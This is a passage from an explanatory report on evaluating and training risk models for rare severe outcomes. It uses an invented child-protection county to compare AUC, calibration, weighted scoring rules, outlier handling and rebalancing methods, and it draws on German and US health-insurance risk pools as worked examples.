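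It's easy to explain a child's grades after the fact, so these stories can't establish how much each event mattered. Lundberg and colleagues reduced the risk of hindsight by not telling the main interviewer the predicted or actual grades. They also report that they didn't find a short list of extra questions in the interviews that would have greatly improved the predictions, since the missing facts were different in each family.

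The effect of collecting more data therefore depends on the kind of data. Adding families reduces learning error but does not change irreducible error. Adding variables reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the model has more patterns to learn from the same number of families. With 20 severe cases a year, the county would soon have far more variables than severe cases.

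A study with a much larger dataset suggests that size alone helps only up to a point. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams could use government registers covering the whole population, with about 4 million people for training. The best register model found 64% of those who had a child, and 55% of the people it flagged had one. Beyond about 100,000 people, extra training data barely helped. The best model using a small survey found 66%, and 91% of the people it flagged had a child. Much of its advantage came from people's answers about whether they intended to have a child, and a model using only those answers matched or beat 62% of the survey entries.

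Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. They found that even a model with perfect data on everyone's age, partnership and intentions would miss between 1% and 17% of the survey's births, depending on how many births come from failed contraception. The best real model missed 34%, so biological chance explains only part of its error. Births are also relatively easy to predict, because people often plan them and they are far more common than severe injuries.

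Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any of this error irreducible without qualification. An outcome that can't be predicted with today's data may be easy to predict with future data, and nobody can know how close current models are to the true limit. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a given set of inputs, so the disagreement is partly about wording. Yan and Rahal are right that a low R² doesn't prove an outcome is random, but a hotline worker has to decide with the records available now.

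Some evidence suggests that newer methods can get more out of the same kind of data. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model on written life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey and had it predict each person's next recorded event. It got both the event and the age right 35% of the time, compared with 15% for the best older method. When the next event was a death, it was right 30% of the time instead of 10%, a big improvement that still missed 70% of the deaths. The model also did not have to predict whether any event would come next. In the Dutch project, however, a language model trained on life histories did slightly worse than ordinary decision trees.

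### Severe cases that nobody reported

The county's 20 severe cases all come from families that somebody reported. Suppose another 10 children die or suffer critical injuries in families with no report. The county then finds 8 of 30 severe cases, so its sensitivity is 27% instead of 40%. Even a perfect hotline model would find only 20 of the 30. If the 10% reporting rate that Munro cites for England applied to severe cases, far more of them would be unreported, but that rate covers all maltreatment, and the most serious cases are probably more likely to be reported.

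Unreported harm also distorts the results for families the agency does know. Munro notes that if a family gets a low score and the child stays at home, the agency usually learns of the error only if someone makes another report. Suppose hospitals wrongly record five more critical injuries as accidents, all in low-scoring families. The county would count these as five correct predictions of no harm and report a sensitivity of 8 out of 20 (40%), when the true figure was 8 out of 25 (32%).

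Such errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Munro points to evidence that low-income families and ethnic minorities are over-represented in the data. A model trained on these records may partly learn which families get reported, and testing it on the same records wouldn't reveal this.

### A high AUC with most severe cases missed

Developers often judge a model by its AUC, the share of pairs of one severe case and one ordinary report in which the model ranks the severe case higher. Suppose the model ranks an average of 250 ordinary reports above each of the 8 severe cases the county catches, and 1,500 above each of the 12 it misses. Of the 20 × 9,980 = 199,600 possible pairs, the model gets 8 × 250 + 12 × 1,500 = 20,000 in the wrong order, so its AUC is about 0.90. Most people would call that very good, yet the model misses 60% of the severe cases.

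A second model might put 12 severe cases in the top 500, again with an average of 250 ordinary reports above each, but rank the other 8 almost at random, with 5,000 above each. It would put 43,000 pairs in the wrong order and have an AUC of only 0.78, but it would find 60% of the severe cases within the county's 500 places. If the county chose between the models by AUC, it would pick the one that finds fewer severe cases.

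This happens because AUC rises when a severe case moves from 5,000th place to 1,500th, even though that move makes no difference to a county that stops at 500. Accuracy, the share of all reports classified correctly, is even less useful here, because a model that never flagged anyone would be 99.8% accurate.

### Measures that fit the agency's decision

An agency with a fixed number of places mainly needs to know how many of the severe cases would be among the families it could reach. This measure is called sensitivity at fixed capacity, and it is 8 out of 20 for the first model and 12 out of 20 for the second. It should be reported alongside the same figure for a simple alternative, such as ranking families by their number of earlier reports, because the Challenge showed how little a complex model may add.

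If staff see probabilities, the agency also needs to check calibration among the top scores, not just over all reports. A model might predict a 3.2% risk for each of the top 500 reports and 0.04% for each of the rest, which implies 16 severe cases in the first group and 4 in the second. If 20 cases occurred but only 8 were in the top group, the total would be right, but the risk shown for families in that group would be twice what it should be.

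Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for medical models and recommend reporting AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the outcome, and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit. Net benefit is the number of cases caught minus a penalty for each false alarm. Suppose the county is willing to give priority to 100 families to reach one severe case. Each false alarm then subtracts 1/99 of a severe case. The first model's net benefit is 8 − 492/99, or about 3 severe cases, and the second's is 12 − 488/99, or about 7. Giving priority to all 10,000 families, if that were possible, would have a net benefit of about −81.

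All these figures need intervals that reflect how few severe cases there are. The county has 10,000 reports, but the model's sensitivity is estimated from only 20 severe cases. If the model catches 8 of them, the exact 95% interval runs from 19% to 64%. With five years of data and 40 caught out of 100, the interval would run from 30% to 50%. The observed rate of severe outcomes in the top 500 is just as uncertain, with an interval of about 0.7% to 3.1%.

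Even the difference between the two models could be luck. If the second caught the same 8 severe cases as the first and 4 more, a standard test would put the chance of a split at least that uneven between equally good models at about one in eight. The Dutch birth project shows how sample size affects this uncertainty in real data. The best survey model was tested on 395 cases, and the interval for its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, was 0.68 to 0.83. The best register model was tested on about a million cases, and its interval was 0.589 to 0.593.

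### Judging forecasts only on the disasters

After a child dies, people ask whether the model predicted the death. Judging a model only by such cases rewards exaggerated forecasts, a problem that Lerch and colleagues demonstrated with three simulated forecasts and call the forecaster's dilemma. The problem is worst where outcomes are hard to predict. In their simulations, when the available information was strong enough, the unexaggerated forecast scored better even on the extreme cases alone. Given the R² values found for family outcomes, the information available in child protection probably isn't that strong.

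Giving extra weight to errors on severe cases doesn't solve the problem, because it rewards forecasts that overstate the risk. If ten families have identical records and one will have a severe outcome, the honest forecast for each is 10%. If the evaluator multiplies the loss for the severe case by 9, the best-scoring forecast becomes (9 × 0.1) ÷ (9 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 50%. Lerch and colleagues state the general rule that weighting by outcome rewards forecasters for multiplying their true probabilities by the weight and rescaling them to sum to 1.

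Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by reporting what they really believe. Lerch and colleagues recommend proper rules that put the weight somewhere else. One is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

loss = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the harm score will be z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual score y was z or less and 0 otherwise. The rule squares the difference between them at every threshold z, multiplies it by the weight w(z), and adds up the results. The weights depend on the threshold and not on what happened, so families who came to no serious harm still count.

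Suppose nine of the ten families end with a harm score of 10 and one with 50. The county cares only about thresholds of 30 and above, so it sets w to 1 for those and 0 for the rest. A forecast that matches the actual frequencies gives each family a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 50. For a family that scores 10, the gap is 0.1 across the 20 points from 30 to 50, so the loss is 20 × 0.1² = 0.2. For the family that scores 50, the gap over the same range is 0.9, so the loss is 20 × 0.9² = 16.2.

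| Forecast for every family | Loss if the score is 10 | Loss if the score is 50 | Average over the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of 50 | 0.2 | 16.2 | 1.8 |
| Certain to be 10 | 0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Certain to be 50 | 20 | 0 | 18.0 |

The forecast of certain disaster scores perfectly on the severe case alone, but across all ten families it scores by far the worst and the honest forecast scores best.

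In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, with the weight on the top 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had a loss of 0.575, against 0.018 for the best possible forecast. But a forecast that ignored all the information and gave the same probabilities every time had a loss of only 0.019. So the weighted score is good at detecting exaggeration, but a county would need a lot of data to tell a useful model from a useless one this way. Concentrating on the tail means relying on fewer cases. Lerch and colleagues also tested whether weighted scores are better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts is right. In general they weren't, and for the most extreme thresholds an ordinary logarithmic score did much better.

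The rule also needs probability forecasts, so an agency can't apply it to a bare score from 1 to 20. Anyone reviewing a death can use a simpler safeguard, which is to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. Lerch and colleagues point out that grouping by forecast, unlike grouping by outcome, doesn't favour exaggerated forecasts. If the child was in one of the county's 9,500 lower-scoring families, the reviewers should look at what happened to all 9,500. They would find 12 severe cases, which is the 0.13% that the model predicted.

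## What happens when extreme cases are removed, capped or kept?

Many analysts remove the most extreme cases before fitting a model, because under squared error a single case can shift the predictions for everyone else. But if the extreme cases are the severe ones, this removes the only examples of what the agency most wants to find.

A common rule is to drop any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the invented county, that rule would delete all 20 severe cases, which are four standard deviations above the mean. Losing them would lower the average score only from 10 to 9.92, so the analyst probably wouldn't notice.

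### How one case can move the whole fit

The influence of a case is how much the fitted model changes when the analyst leaves that case out. In a least-squares model, leaving a case out changes its own prediction by

e × h ÷ (1 − h)

Here e is the case's error when the model is fitted with that case included, and h is its leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual its inputs are. For a model with one input x, the leverage is 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ Σ(xⱼ − x̄)², where x̄ is the average input. So a case has a lot of influence if its outcome is far from the prediction, and even more if its inputs are unusual.

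Analysts have several standard ways to limit influence:

- Trimming drops a fixed number of cases, k, from each end. If the outcomes in order are y₁ to yₙ, the trimmed mean is (yₖ₊₁ + … + yₙ₋ₖ) ÷ (n − 2k).
- Capping keeps every case but replaces any outcome above a limit c with the limit itself, so the model is fitted to min(y, c). Winsorizing does this at both ends, usually at chosen percentiles.
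- The Huber loss leaves the data alone and changes the loss function. It is ½e² for errors up to a chosen size δ, and δ|e| − ½δ² for larger ones. Beyond δ the loss grows in a straight line, so a case with an enormous error pulls on the fit no harder than a case with an error of δ.

### One severe case in a hundred

Suppose 99 families have a harm score of 10 and one has a score of 1,000. A model with no inputs must give all 100 the same prediction.

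| Method | Prediction for everyone | Error on each ordinary case | Error on the severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the severe case | 19.9 | 9.9 too high | 980.1 too low |
| Cap outcomes at 50 | 10.4 | 0.4 too high | 989.6 too low |
| Huber loss, δ = 10 | 10.1 | 0.1 too high | 989.9 too low |
| Remove the severe case | 10 | 0 | 990 too low |

Keeping the severe case nearly doubles the prediction for 99 families to whom nothing serious happened. It reduces the error on that case by 1%, and the model still can't identify the affected family.

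Which model looks better depends on the measure. Over all 100 families, the mean squared error is 9,703 with the severe case kept and 9,801 with it removed, so keeping it is slightly better. The mean absolute error, which doesn't square the errors, is 19.6 with the case kept and 9.9 with it removed, so removing it is much better.

Testing on cleaned data would be badly misleading. If the analyst removes the severe case from the test data as well as the training data, the model that predicts 10 has no error, while the model that predicts 19.9 is wrong about every family. This can easily happen by accident when a developer cleans the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test cases. The test data should keep every severe case whose record is correct, whatever the analyst does to the training data.

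### When an input marks the severe case

Suppose the agency also records a marker that only the severe family has. A least-squares model that uses the marker predicts 1,000 for that family and 10 for the rest, with no errors. A model fitted with the Huber loss makes the same predictions, because they leave no errors to penalize. If outcomes are capped at 50, the model predicts 50 for the severe family, which is far too low but still the highest prediction. If the analyst removes the severe case, no remaining family has the marker, so the model can't estimate its effect.

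Real markers are less exact. Suppose 10 of the 100 families have the marker, the severe one and 9 ordinary ones:

| Method | Prediction for the 10 marked families | Prediction for the other 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the severe case | 109 | 10 |
| Cap outcomes at 50 | 14 | 10 |
| Huber loss, δ = 10 | 11.1 | 10 |
| Remove the severe case | 10 | 10 |

An agency with room for 10 families would find the severe one with any of the first three methods, since all of them rank the marked families highest. After removal, every family has the same prediction, and choosing 10 at random would find the severe one only a tenth of the time. Removing a severe case therefore does the most damage when the records contain some warning of it, because without a warning, keeping the case just raises everyone's prediction.

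Capping is a reasonable compromise here, but it can change the ranking too. Suppose 10 of the unmarked families share another feature and each has a harm score of 30. The marked families rank first, at 109 against 30, if the severe case is kept as it is, but second, at 14 against 30, if outcomes are capped at 50. The choice of cap is therefore partly a judgement about how many moderate harms are as bad as one death, and an analyst shouldn't make it just to get a neater fit.

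### One setting from ignoring large errors to chasing them

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, put these choices on a single scale. An ordinary model minimizes the average of the losses f₁ to f_N. Theirs minimizes

(1/t) × log[(1/N) × Σ exp(t × fᵢ)]

where the analyst chooses the number t, called the tilt. As t approaches 0, the formula becomes the plain average. As t rises, it approaches the largest single loss, and as t falls below 0 it approaches the smallest. In a longer paper, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), they show that each case's pull on the fit gets the weight

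exp(t × fᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(t × fⱼ)

A positive tilt therefore gives more weight to the cases that the model currently predicts worst, and a negative tilt gives them less. For the 100 families with no inputs and squared error, the results are:

| Tilt t | Prediction for everyone | Error on each ordinary case | Error on the severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.00001 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 990 |
| −0.000001 | 13.8 | 3.8 | 986 |
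| 0 | 19.9 | 9.9 | 980 |
| 0.000001 | 34.7 | 24.7 | 965 |
| 0.00001 | 314 | 304 | 686 |
| Very large | 505 | 495 | 495 |

The tilts are tiny because the severe case's squared error is close to a million. At the top of the table, the severe case has little or no effect on the model's prediction. At the bottom, the model predicts the midpoint between 10 and 1,000, which is far too high for the ordinary cases and far too low for the severe one.

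With several inputs, tilting can change the slope of the boundary between flagged and unflagged cases as well as its position, so it could change which families rank highest. Li and colleagues contrast this with lowering the cutoff of a logistic model, which only shifts the boundary. Their algorithms took two to three times as long as ordinary fitting, but the extra time is small for a model of 10,000 reports. The accuracy lost on ordinary cases may matter more. Wibbeke, Rohjans and Rauh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression*, found a similar loss with most methods that favour rare cases.

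The harder problem is choosing the sign of the tilt. A negative tilt makes sense if the largest errors come from bad records, and a positive one if they come from severe cases. A child protection dataset will contain both, and the size of the error doesn't distinguish them. Li and colleagues also describe a version with two levels of tilting that can handle noisy records and rare classes together, but the analyst still needs a way to sort cases into groups.

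### Why a single rare example may be worth keeping

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical argument for fitting even the strangest cases. Feldman tries to explain why the most accurate image classifiers fit their training data almost perfectly, including examples that look like mistakes. Under standard theory, a model should ignore such examples.

Feldman treats data as a mixture of many small subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. In a long-tailed dataset, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so many will appear only once in a sample. Some of these are "atypical", with a frequency of about 1 in n, where n is the number of training examples. Another member will probably appear in the next n cases, so learning from the first is useful. Others are "outliers", so rare that another example may never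 appear.

One example isn't enough to tell whether a case is a useless outlier or an atypical case worth learning. In the county, a type of severe case that makes up 1 in 10,000 cases would occur about once a year, while a type that makes up 1 in a million would occur about once a century. Either could appear once in this year's data, and the files would look equally strange. Feldman concludes that a model can avoid missing the atypical cases only by learning the outliers too. Learning a useless outlier does little harm, because the model will hardly ever apply it.

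Feldman defines memorization by comparing two models, as the definition of influence does. For a training example with inputs xᵢ and label yᵢ,

memorization = P(model trained on all the data predicts yᵢ) − P(model trained without example i predicts yᵢ)

A value near 1 means the model gets the example right only because that example was in its training data.

Fitting examples that are the only one of their kind can reduce error substantially. In one of Feldman's calculations, there are 50,000 subpopulations, the frequency of the i-th most common is proportional to 1/i, and the model has 50,000 training examples. About 17% of those examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

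Feldman also cites experiments with differential privacy, a technique that strictly limits how much any one record can affect a model, and so prevents memorization. On a set of photographed house numbers, it reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%. Child protection files raise serious privacy concerns, so an agency might well want such a limit, but Feldman's theory implies that accuracy can fall most for the less common groups.

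*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), accepts the theoretical argument for memorization but warns that memorizing incorrect records can harm a model when there are many of them, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

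Feldman's argument is hard to apply to child abuse because it supports memorizing a doubtful label only when that label is the most likely one for its subpopulation. If a child dies, most families with similar files will not have a death. A model that memorized the case would predict a death for all of them and would nearly always be wrong. The argument therefore supports keeping the case in the data, where it can raise the estimated risk for similar families, but not fitting it exactly.

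Analysts can't identify errors just by measuring how much training on an example changes the model's prediction for that example. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, reports that this effect is large for both mislabelled examples and useful rare ones. A developer who deleted every example with a large effect would delete both kinds.

### When removal is justified

The strongest reason to remove a case is that its record is wrong. Suppose the score of 1,000 should have been 10.00, but someone missed the decimal point. All 100 families then had the same outcome, and keeping the typing error makes every prediction 9.9 too high. The effect is worse when 10 families have the marker, because the typing error raises each of their predictions from 10 to 109. If only one family has the marker, its leverage is 1, the highest possible value, so the model fits whatever number is in the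 record. The prediction error for that family is then zero, and a search for large prediction errors won't find the mistake.

Another reason is that the estimated average is unstable. Suppose 1 family in 100 has a score of 1,000 and the rest score 10, so the true average is 19.9. A sample of 100 families will include no severe case 37% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. The estimated average is 10 with none, 19.9 with one and 29.8 with two. If an agency refitted its model every year, one family could roughly double or halve everyone's prediction.

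Removing all severe cases makes the estimate stable but always 9.9 too low. Keeping them gives a typical error of 19.7 with 25 families, about 9.9 with 100, and 3.1 with 1,000. Removal is therefore better with 25 families, about as bad with 100, and much worse with 1,000. So instability is a reason to remove real severe cases only when there are few data, and large agencies usually have thousands of reports.

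Distortion of the average is an even weaker reason to remove severe cases when the outcome is a yes or a no. A death then counts as 1, like any other event, and can't distort the average by its size. Developers may still leave severe cases out for other reasons. For example, when developers built the model for Hello Baby, Allegheny County's support programme for families with newborns, they left out children who had died.

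The county has only 20 severe cases a year, so staff could read every file before anyone deletes a record. If the file doesn't show whether to delete a record, the analyst can fit the model with and without the case, see which families move up or down the ranking, and write down the decision.

### Capped costs in German health insurance

German statutory health insurance is an unusually well-documented example of this choice. Its competing insurers cover about 76 million people. A central fund pays each insurer according to its members' predicted costs, which come from a regression on age, sex, recorded illnesses and region. The payments are meant to remove insurers' incentive to avoid sick people.

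Like the county's model, the formula underestimates the costs of the most extreme cases. In 2024 it covered 36.6% of costs for members who died that year, 105.1% for members who survived, and 48.8% for members who spent time in hospital, according to the responsible federal office's results (Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung, *Risikostrukturausgleich Ergebnisse des Jahresausgleichs 2024*, 2026).

An insurer can absorb such shortfalls if overpayments for its other members offset them. *Macht der medizinische Fortschritt die Wiedereinführung des Risikopools erforderlich?*, an article from the research institute bifg, points out that this is fair to competing insurers only if the extremely expensive patients are spread evenly among them. A small insurer that happens to have two or three such patients could have too few overpayments to cover them.

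Since 2021 a separate risk pool has shared these costs. It reimburses the insurer for 80% of a member's eligible costs above a threshold, which was €100,000 in the first year and €115,728.66 for 2024, according to a notice from the Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung (2025). The pool paid out €8.55 billion for 2024, or 2.7% of all payments to insurers.

Before the pool began, *Weiterentwicklung des Morbi-RSA* (2017), a paper from the large insurer BARMER, described a disagreement about whom such a scheme should cover. An outlier could be anyone with very high costs, or only someone whose costs are far above what the formula pays. A patient who needs the same expensive drug every year might be an outlier only in the first sense, because the formula can predict the cost. Capping and the German pool use the first definition, while the Huber loss uses something like the second.

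The government's scientific advisers compared the 2021 formula with and without the pool. The Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung's *Informationsveranstaltung zu den Gutachten zum Risikostrukturausgleich* (2025), the slides from a briefing on their report, gives the results:

| Measure | Without the pool | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 25.4% | 57.6% |
| Cumming's prediction measure | 24.6% | 28.0% |
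| Mean absolute error per person | €2,764 | €2,641 |

Cumming's prediction measure resembles R² but uses absolute errors instead of squared ones, so extreme cases distort it less. R² more than doubled, while Cumming's measure rose only slightly and the mean absolute error fell by about 4%.

Suppose a patient costs €1,000,000 and the formula pays the insurer €20,000. Without the pool, the insurer is €980,000 short. Under the 2024 rules, the pool pays about €707,000, which reduces the shortfall to about €273,000. The absolute error falls by 72% and the squared error by 92%. A small number of patients like this account for much of the total squared error, so paying most of their bills from the pool greatly raises R².

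In Germany, R² rose from 24.8% in 2020 to 58.1% in 2021. The pool pays after the costs are known, but the calculation counts its payments as if they were part of the prediction. The higher R² therefore doesn't mean that the formula has become better at predicting who will be expensive, though someone who saw only the two figures could easily think so.

The pool seems to work as a way of sharing costs. The advisers concluded that it had achieved its aims of reducing unfair competition and the incentive to avoid expensive patients. They also found that the newer formulas worked well despite the disruption of the pandemic, and that the pool seemed to make them more stable. They suggested a possible later review of the pool's effect on efficiency, since an insurer that pays only 20% of the costs above the threshold has less reason to control them. Extreme claims also need checking, and the law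 requires an annual audit of the pool's claims, which Farbmacher (2022) describes in *Gutachten zur Risikopoolprüfung*.

### The American version

The United States has a similar pool for health plans that individuals and small employers buy. It pays 60% of a patient's costs above $1 million. For 2025 it paid insurers $851.3 million in the individual market and $420.3 million in the small-group market, according to the *Summary Report on Individual and Small Group Market Risk Adjustment Transfers* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs the scheme. Insurers fund it through a charge of 0.47% of premiums in the individual market and 0.62% in the small-group market.

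In the United States, CMS's *2026 Benefit Year Final HHS Risk Adjustment Model Coefficients* (2025) explains that the agency removed 60% of costs above $1 million before fitting the models. If a patient cost $3 million, the pool would pay $1.2 million and the models would use the remaining $1.8 million. This partial cap removes exactly the amount that the pool covers, so the costs left out of the regression are still paid.

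A child protection agency can't copy this arrangement directly, because it can't reimburse a family after a child's death. If it removes or caps severe cases in its training data, it needs another way to catch such cases before the harm happens, such as a rule that staff investigate certain injuries whatever the model's score.

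## Can a model be trained to do better on rare cases, and what does that cost?

A model can learn from severe cases only if they stay in its training data, but 20 cases among 10,000 have little influence on most of an ordinary fit. Developers can give those cases more weight, or train the model to predict something other than an average. Most of these methods reduce the error on rare cases, but they usually increase it on common ones and often leave the same families at the top of the list.

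### Giving rare cases more weight

The simplest method multiplies each case's squared error by a weight wᵢ, so that the computer minimises

Σ wᵢ × (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the outcome and ŷᵢ the prediction. Take again the ten families with identical records, nine with a harm score of 10 and one with 50. With equal weights, the best prediction is 14. If the severe case gets a weight of 9, the best prediction is (9 × 10 + 9 × 50) ÷ 18 = 30. The error on the severe case falls from 36 points to 20, but the error on each of the other nine rises from 4 points to 20. The total unweighted squared error rises from 1,440 to 4,000.

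The weighted model still predicts an average, but for a hypothetical county where the ratio of such severe cases to other cases is nine times what it is in the real one. A screener who reads 30 as the expected harm in the real county will badly overestimate it.

Developers usually base the weights on rarity. They often weight each case by 1/dᵅ, where d measures how common similar outcomes are. Setting α to 0 weights all cases equally, and setting it to 1 gives each part of the outcome range about the same total weight. Moukpe, Chan and Zhang tested this on five datasets in *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025). The best α ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 and had no clear relationship to how unbalanced the data were, so developers have to find it by trial and error.

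Rarity isn't the same as importance, which is why some methods use a relevance function, the analyst's score for how much each outcome value matters. Wibbeke and colleagues propose combining the two in a ratio:

weight = how common the outcome should be, given the agency's priorities ÷ how common it is

A weight of 2 means the outcome appears half as often as it should, given the agency's priorities. Setting weights this way at least requires the agency to write its priorities down. But the researchers had no expert priorities for their test datasets, so they treated all outcome values as equally important, and the weights depended only on rarity. They also tried the usual automatic relevance function, which is 0 at the median and reaches 1 at 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles. It failed to give sensible values for 13 of their 42 real datasets, and they dropped it from that part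 of the study.

### Scoring errors by relevance

A developer who cares mostly about rare values also needs a measure that reflects this. The best known is the squared error-relevance area, or SERA. For each cutoff t between 0 and 1, it adds up the squared errors of all cases with a relevance φ of at least t, then adds up those totals over all the cutoffs:

SERA = ∫₀¹ Σ_{φ(yᵢ) ≥ t} (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² dt

A case with a relevance of 0.3 is included at every cutoff from 0 to 0.3, so its squared error gets a weight of 0.3. SERA is therefore a weighted sum of squared errors, Σ φ(yᵢ) × (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)².

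Avelino and colleagues illustrate the difference with two made-up models of fuel consumption. Both have a mean squared error of 0.955 over ten cars. The model that is accurate for ordinary cars has a SERA of 7.885, while the one that is accurate for cars with high consumption has a SERA of 0.076.

However, SERA rewards exaggerated predictions because its weights depend on the outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma. An agency that chose its model by SERA alone could end up with one that labels every family dangerous.

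### Copying and inventing severe cases

Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss function. Random oversampling copies rare cases, and random undersampling deletes common ones. For most models, adding eight copies of a severe case has the same effect as giving it a weight of nine. The copies contain no new information, and a flexible model may memorise them.

Other methods invent new cases. SMOTER, a regression version of a method called SMOTE, works as follows:

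1. Use a relevance function and a cutoff to divide the training cases into rare and common.
2. Delete some of the common cases at random.
3. Pick a rare case and one of the rare cases with the most similar records.
4. Create a new case at a random point between the two. Its outcome is an average of theirs, weighted towards the nearer one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough rare cases.

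With only 20 severe cases, even the most similar pair may have little in common. Suppose one is a newborn with no earlier reports and the other is a twelve-year-old with ten. Interpolating halfway between them produces a six-year-old with five earlier reports, whose family may be no more dangerous than average. A variant called SMOGN reduces this risk by interpolating only between cases that are close together. When they are too far apart, it copies one case and adds a little random noise. Another variant, WERCS, needs no cutoff because it uses each case's relevance to set the probability of copying or deleting it.

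Neural networks have an additional problem with rare cases because they learn from small batches of data. If the county trained one on random batches of 100 reports, about 82% of the batches would contain no severe case. Moukpe and colleagues sort the cases by outcome, divide them into as many groups as a batch has places, and fill each batch with one case from each group. With this method, the county would need batches of at least 500 reports to get a severe case in every batch. The method doesn't change how common severe cases are in the training data, so it shouldn't distort the predictions the way weighting does. In one of their datasets, leaving out this method raised the error modestly, from 0.313 to 0.333 on a measure that averages the error on all cases with the error on rare ones.

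### What the comparisons found

Avelino and colleagues tested six resampling methods, and no resampling, on 180 pairings of 30 datasets with six types of model. Judged by SERA, no resampling was best in only 15 pairings, but the most successful method, which adds noisy copies of rare cases, was best in only 39.5 (ties count as fractions). By a different measure, simple copying was best most often.

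The type of model often mattered more than the resampling. Random forests trained on the original data had an average SERA rank of 13.6 out of the 42 combinations. No neural network or support vector machine ranked better than 23.9, whatever resampling it used. An agency with a poor model would therefore probably gain more from replacing it than from rebalancing its data.

In a larger study of 218 datasets, *Imbalanced Regression Pipeline Recommendation*, the same researchers (Avelino, Cavalcanti and Cruz, 2025) again found no combination that was consistently best, so they trained a model to recommend one based on a dataset's characteristics. They compared its choices with six general-purpose tools that pick a model automatically but don't rebalance the data. Where rare cases made up more than about 15% of the data, the recommendations gave significantly better SERA than all six tools. Where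 rare cases were less common, the recommendations had no significant advantage over five of the six. This is discouraging for an agency whose severe cases are 0.2% of its reports, far below that 15%.

Wibbeke and colleagues looked most closely at how training for rare cases affects accuracy on common ones. They compared 46 combinations of relevance function and rebalancing method with untreated models on 10 synthetic and 42 real datasets, training each model 50 times. Most methods improved predictions for rare values and worsened them for common ones, and the methods with the largest gains generally had the largest losses. Which method worked best depended on the type of model. Neural networks did best when the researchers only added rare cases, random forests mostly benefited from deleting common ones as well, and XGBoost did best with a weighted loss. Results varied so much between datasets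 that it was impossible to tell from the plots of average error which method was best.

Results from Moukpe and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the trade-off is. Their method combines flexible weights, the balanced batches described above and a penalty for poor correlation between predictions and outcomes. The table compares its mean absolute error with that of DenseLoss, an older weighting method.

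| What the model predicted | Change in error on rare cases | Change in error on all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Change in proton intensity from solar storms | −30% | +159% |
| Peak proton intensity from solar storms | −16% | +41% |
| Shares of online news articles | −10% | +20% |
| Torque in a robot arm | −9% | −5% |
| Comments on blog posts | −5% | +66% |

DenseLoss already favours rare cases, so these figures show what happens when a model favours them even more, not how it compares with an ordinary model. The robot arm is the only example where error fell both on rare cases and overall. For blog comments, error on rare cases fell by 5% but overall error rose by 66%, a trade-off few agencies would accept.

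The correlation penalty may be the most useful part for an agency that ranks its cases. On the first solar dataset, adding it raised the correlation between predictions and outcomes among the rare cases from 0.35 to 0.70 and also reduced the overall error.

*Regression Augmentation With Data-Driven Segmentation* (Alahyari, Mehdipour Ghobadlou and Domaratzki, 2025) reports gains on rare cases without any obvious loss of overall accuracy. The method flags unusual cases by their distance from the centre of the data, trains a neural network to generate thousands of artificial cases like them, and keeps the closest match for each real one. On 32 datasets, it beat training on the untreated data more often than not, on both ordinary error and SERA. Both can improve if the untreated model fitted poorly, which is more likely with little data, and 14 of the datasets had fewer than 600 cases. The paper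 reports how often the method won but not by how much, so the gains could be tiny. The method also measures unusualness from the inputs and outcome together, so a harmless family with a strange file would count as rare.

*Hybrid Imbalanced Regression Through Unified Data-Level and Algorithm-Level Balancing* (Shahbazi, Mohammadi and Afsharchi, 2026) combines invented cases with a weighted loss, on the theory that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. It reports better predictions than standard models on 16 datasets.

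### Averaging two models

A simple way to reduce the side effects is to train one model with rebalancing and one without, then average their predictions. Wibbeke and colleagues tested this with neural networks on their 42 real datasets. On rare values, the averaged predictions beat the model without rebalancing in more datasets than the rebalanced model did alone. On common values, the rebalanced model did worse than the model without rebalancing in most datasets, while the averaged predictions did better about as often as they did worse. A plain average also worked better than more elaborate ways of combining the two models.

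In the ten-family example, the ordinary model predicts 14, the weighted one predicts 30, and their average is 22. Using the average makes half the shift and reduces the error on the severe case from 36 points to 28. Total squared error rises from 1,440 with the ordinary model to 2,080, compared with 4,000 with the weighted one. Half the shift adds only a quarter as much squared error because the increase grows with the square of the prediction's distance from the mean.

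In this example, the developer could get the same prediction from a single model by giving the severe case a weight of about 4 instead of 9. So part of the benefit of averaging may come from correcting weights that were too heavy. But averaging two separately trained networks also cancels some of their chance errors, which a smaller weight wouldn't do.

### Rebalancing a yes-or-no outcome

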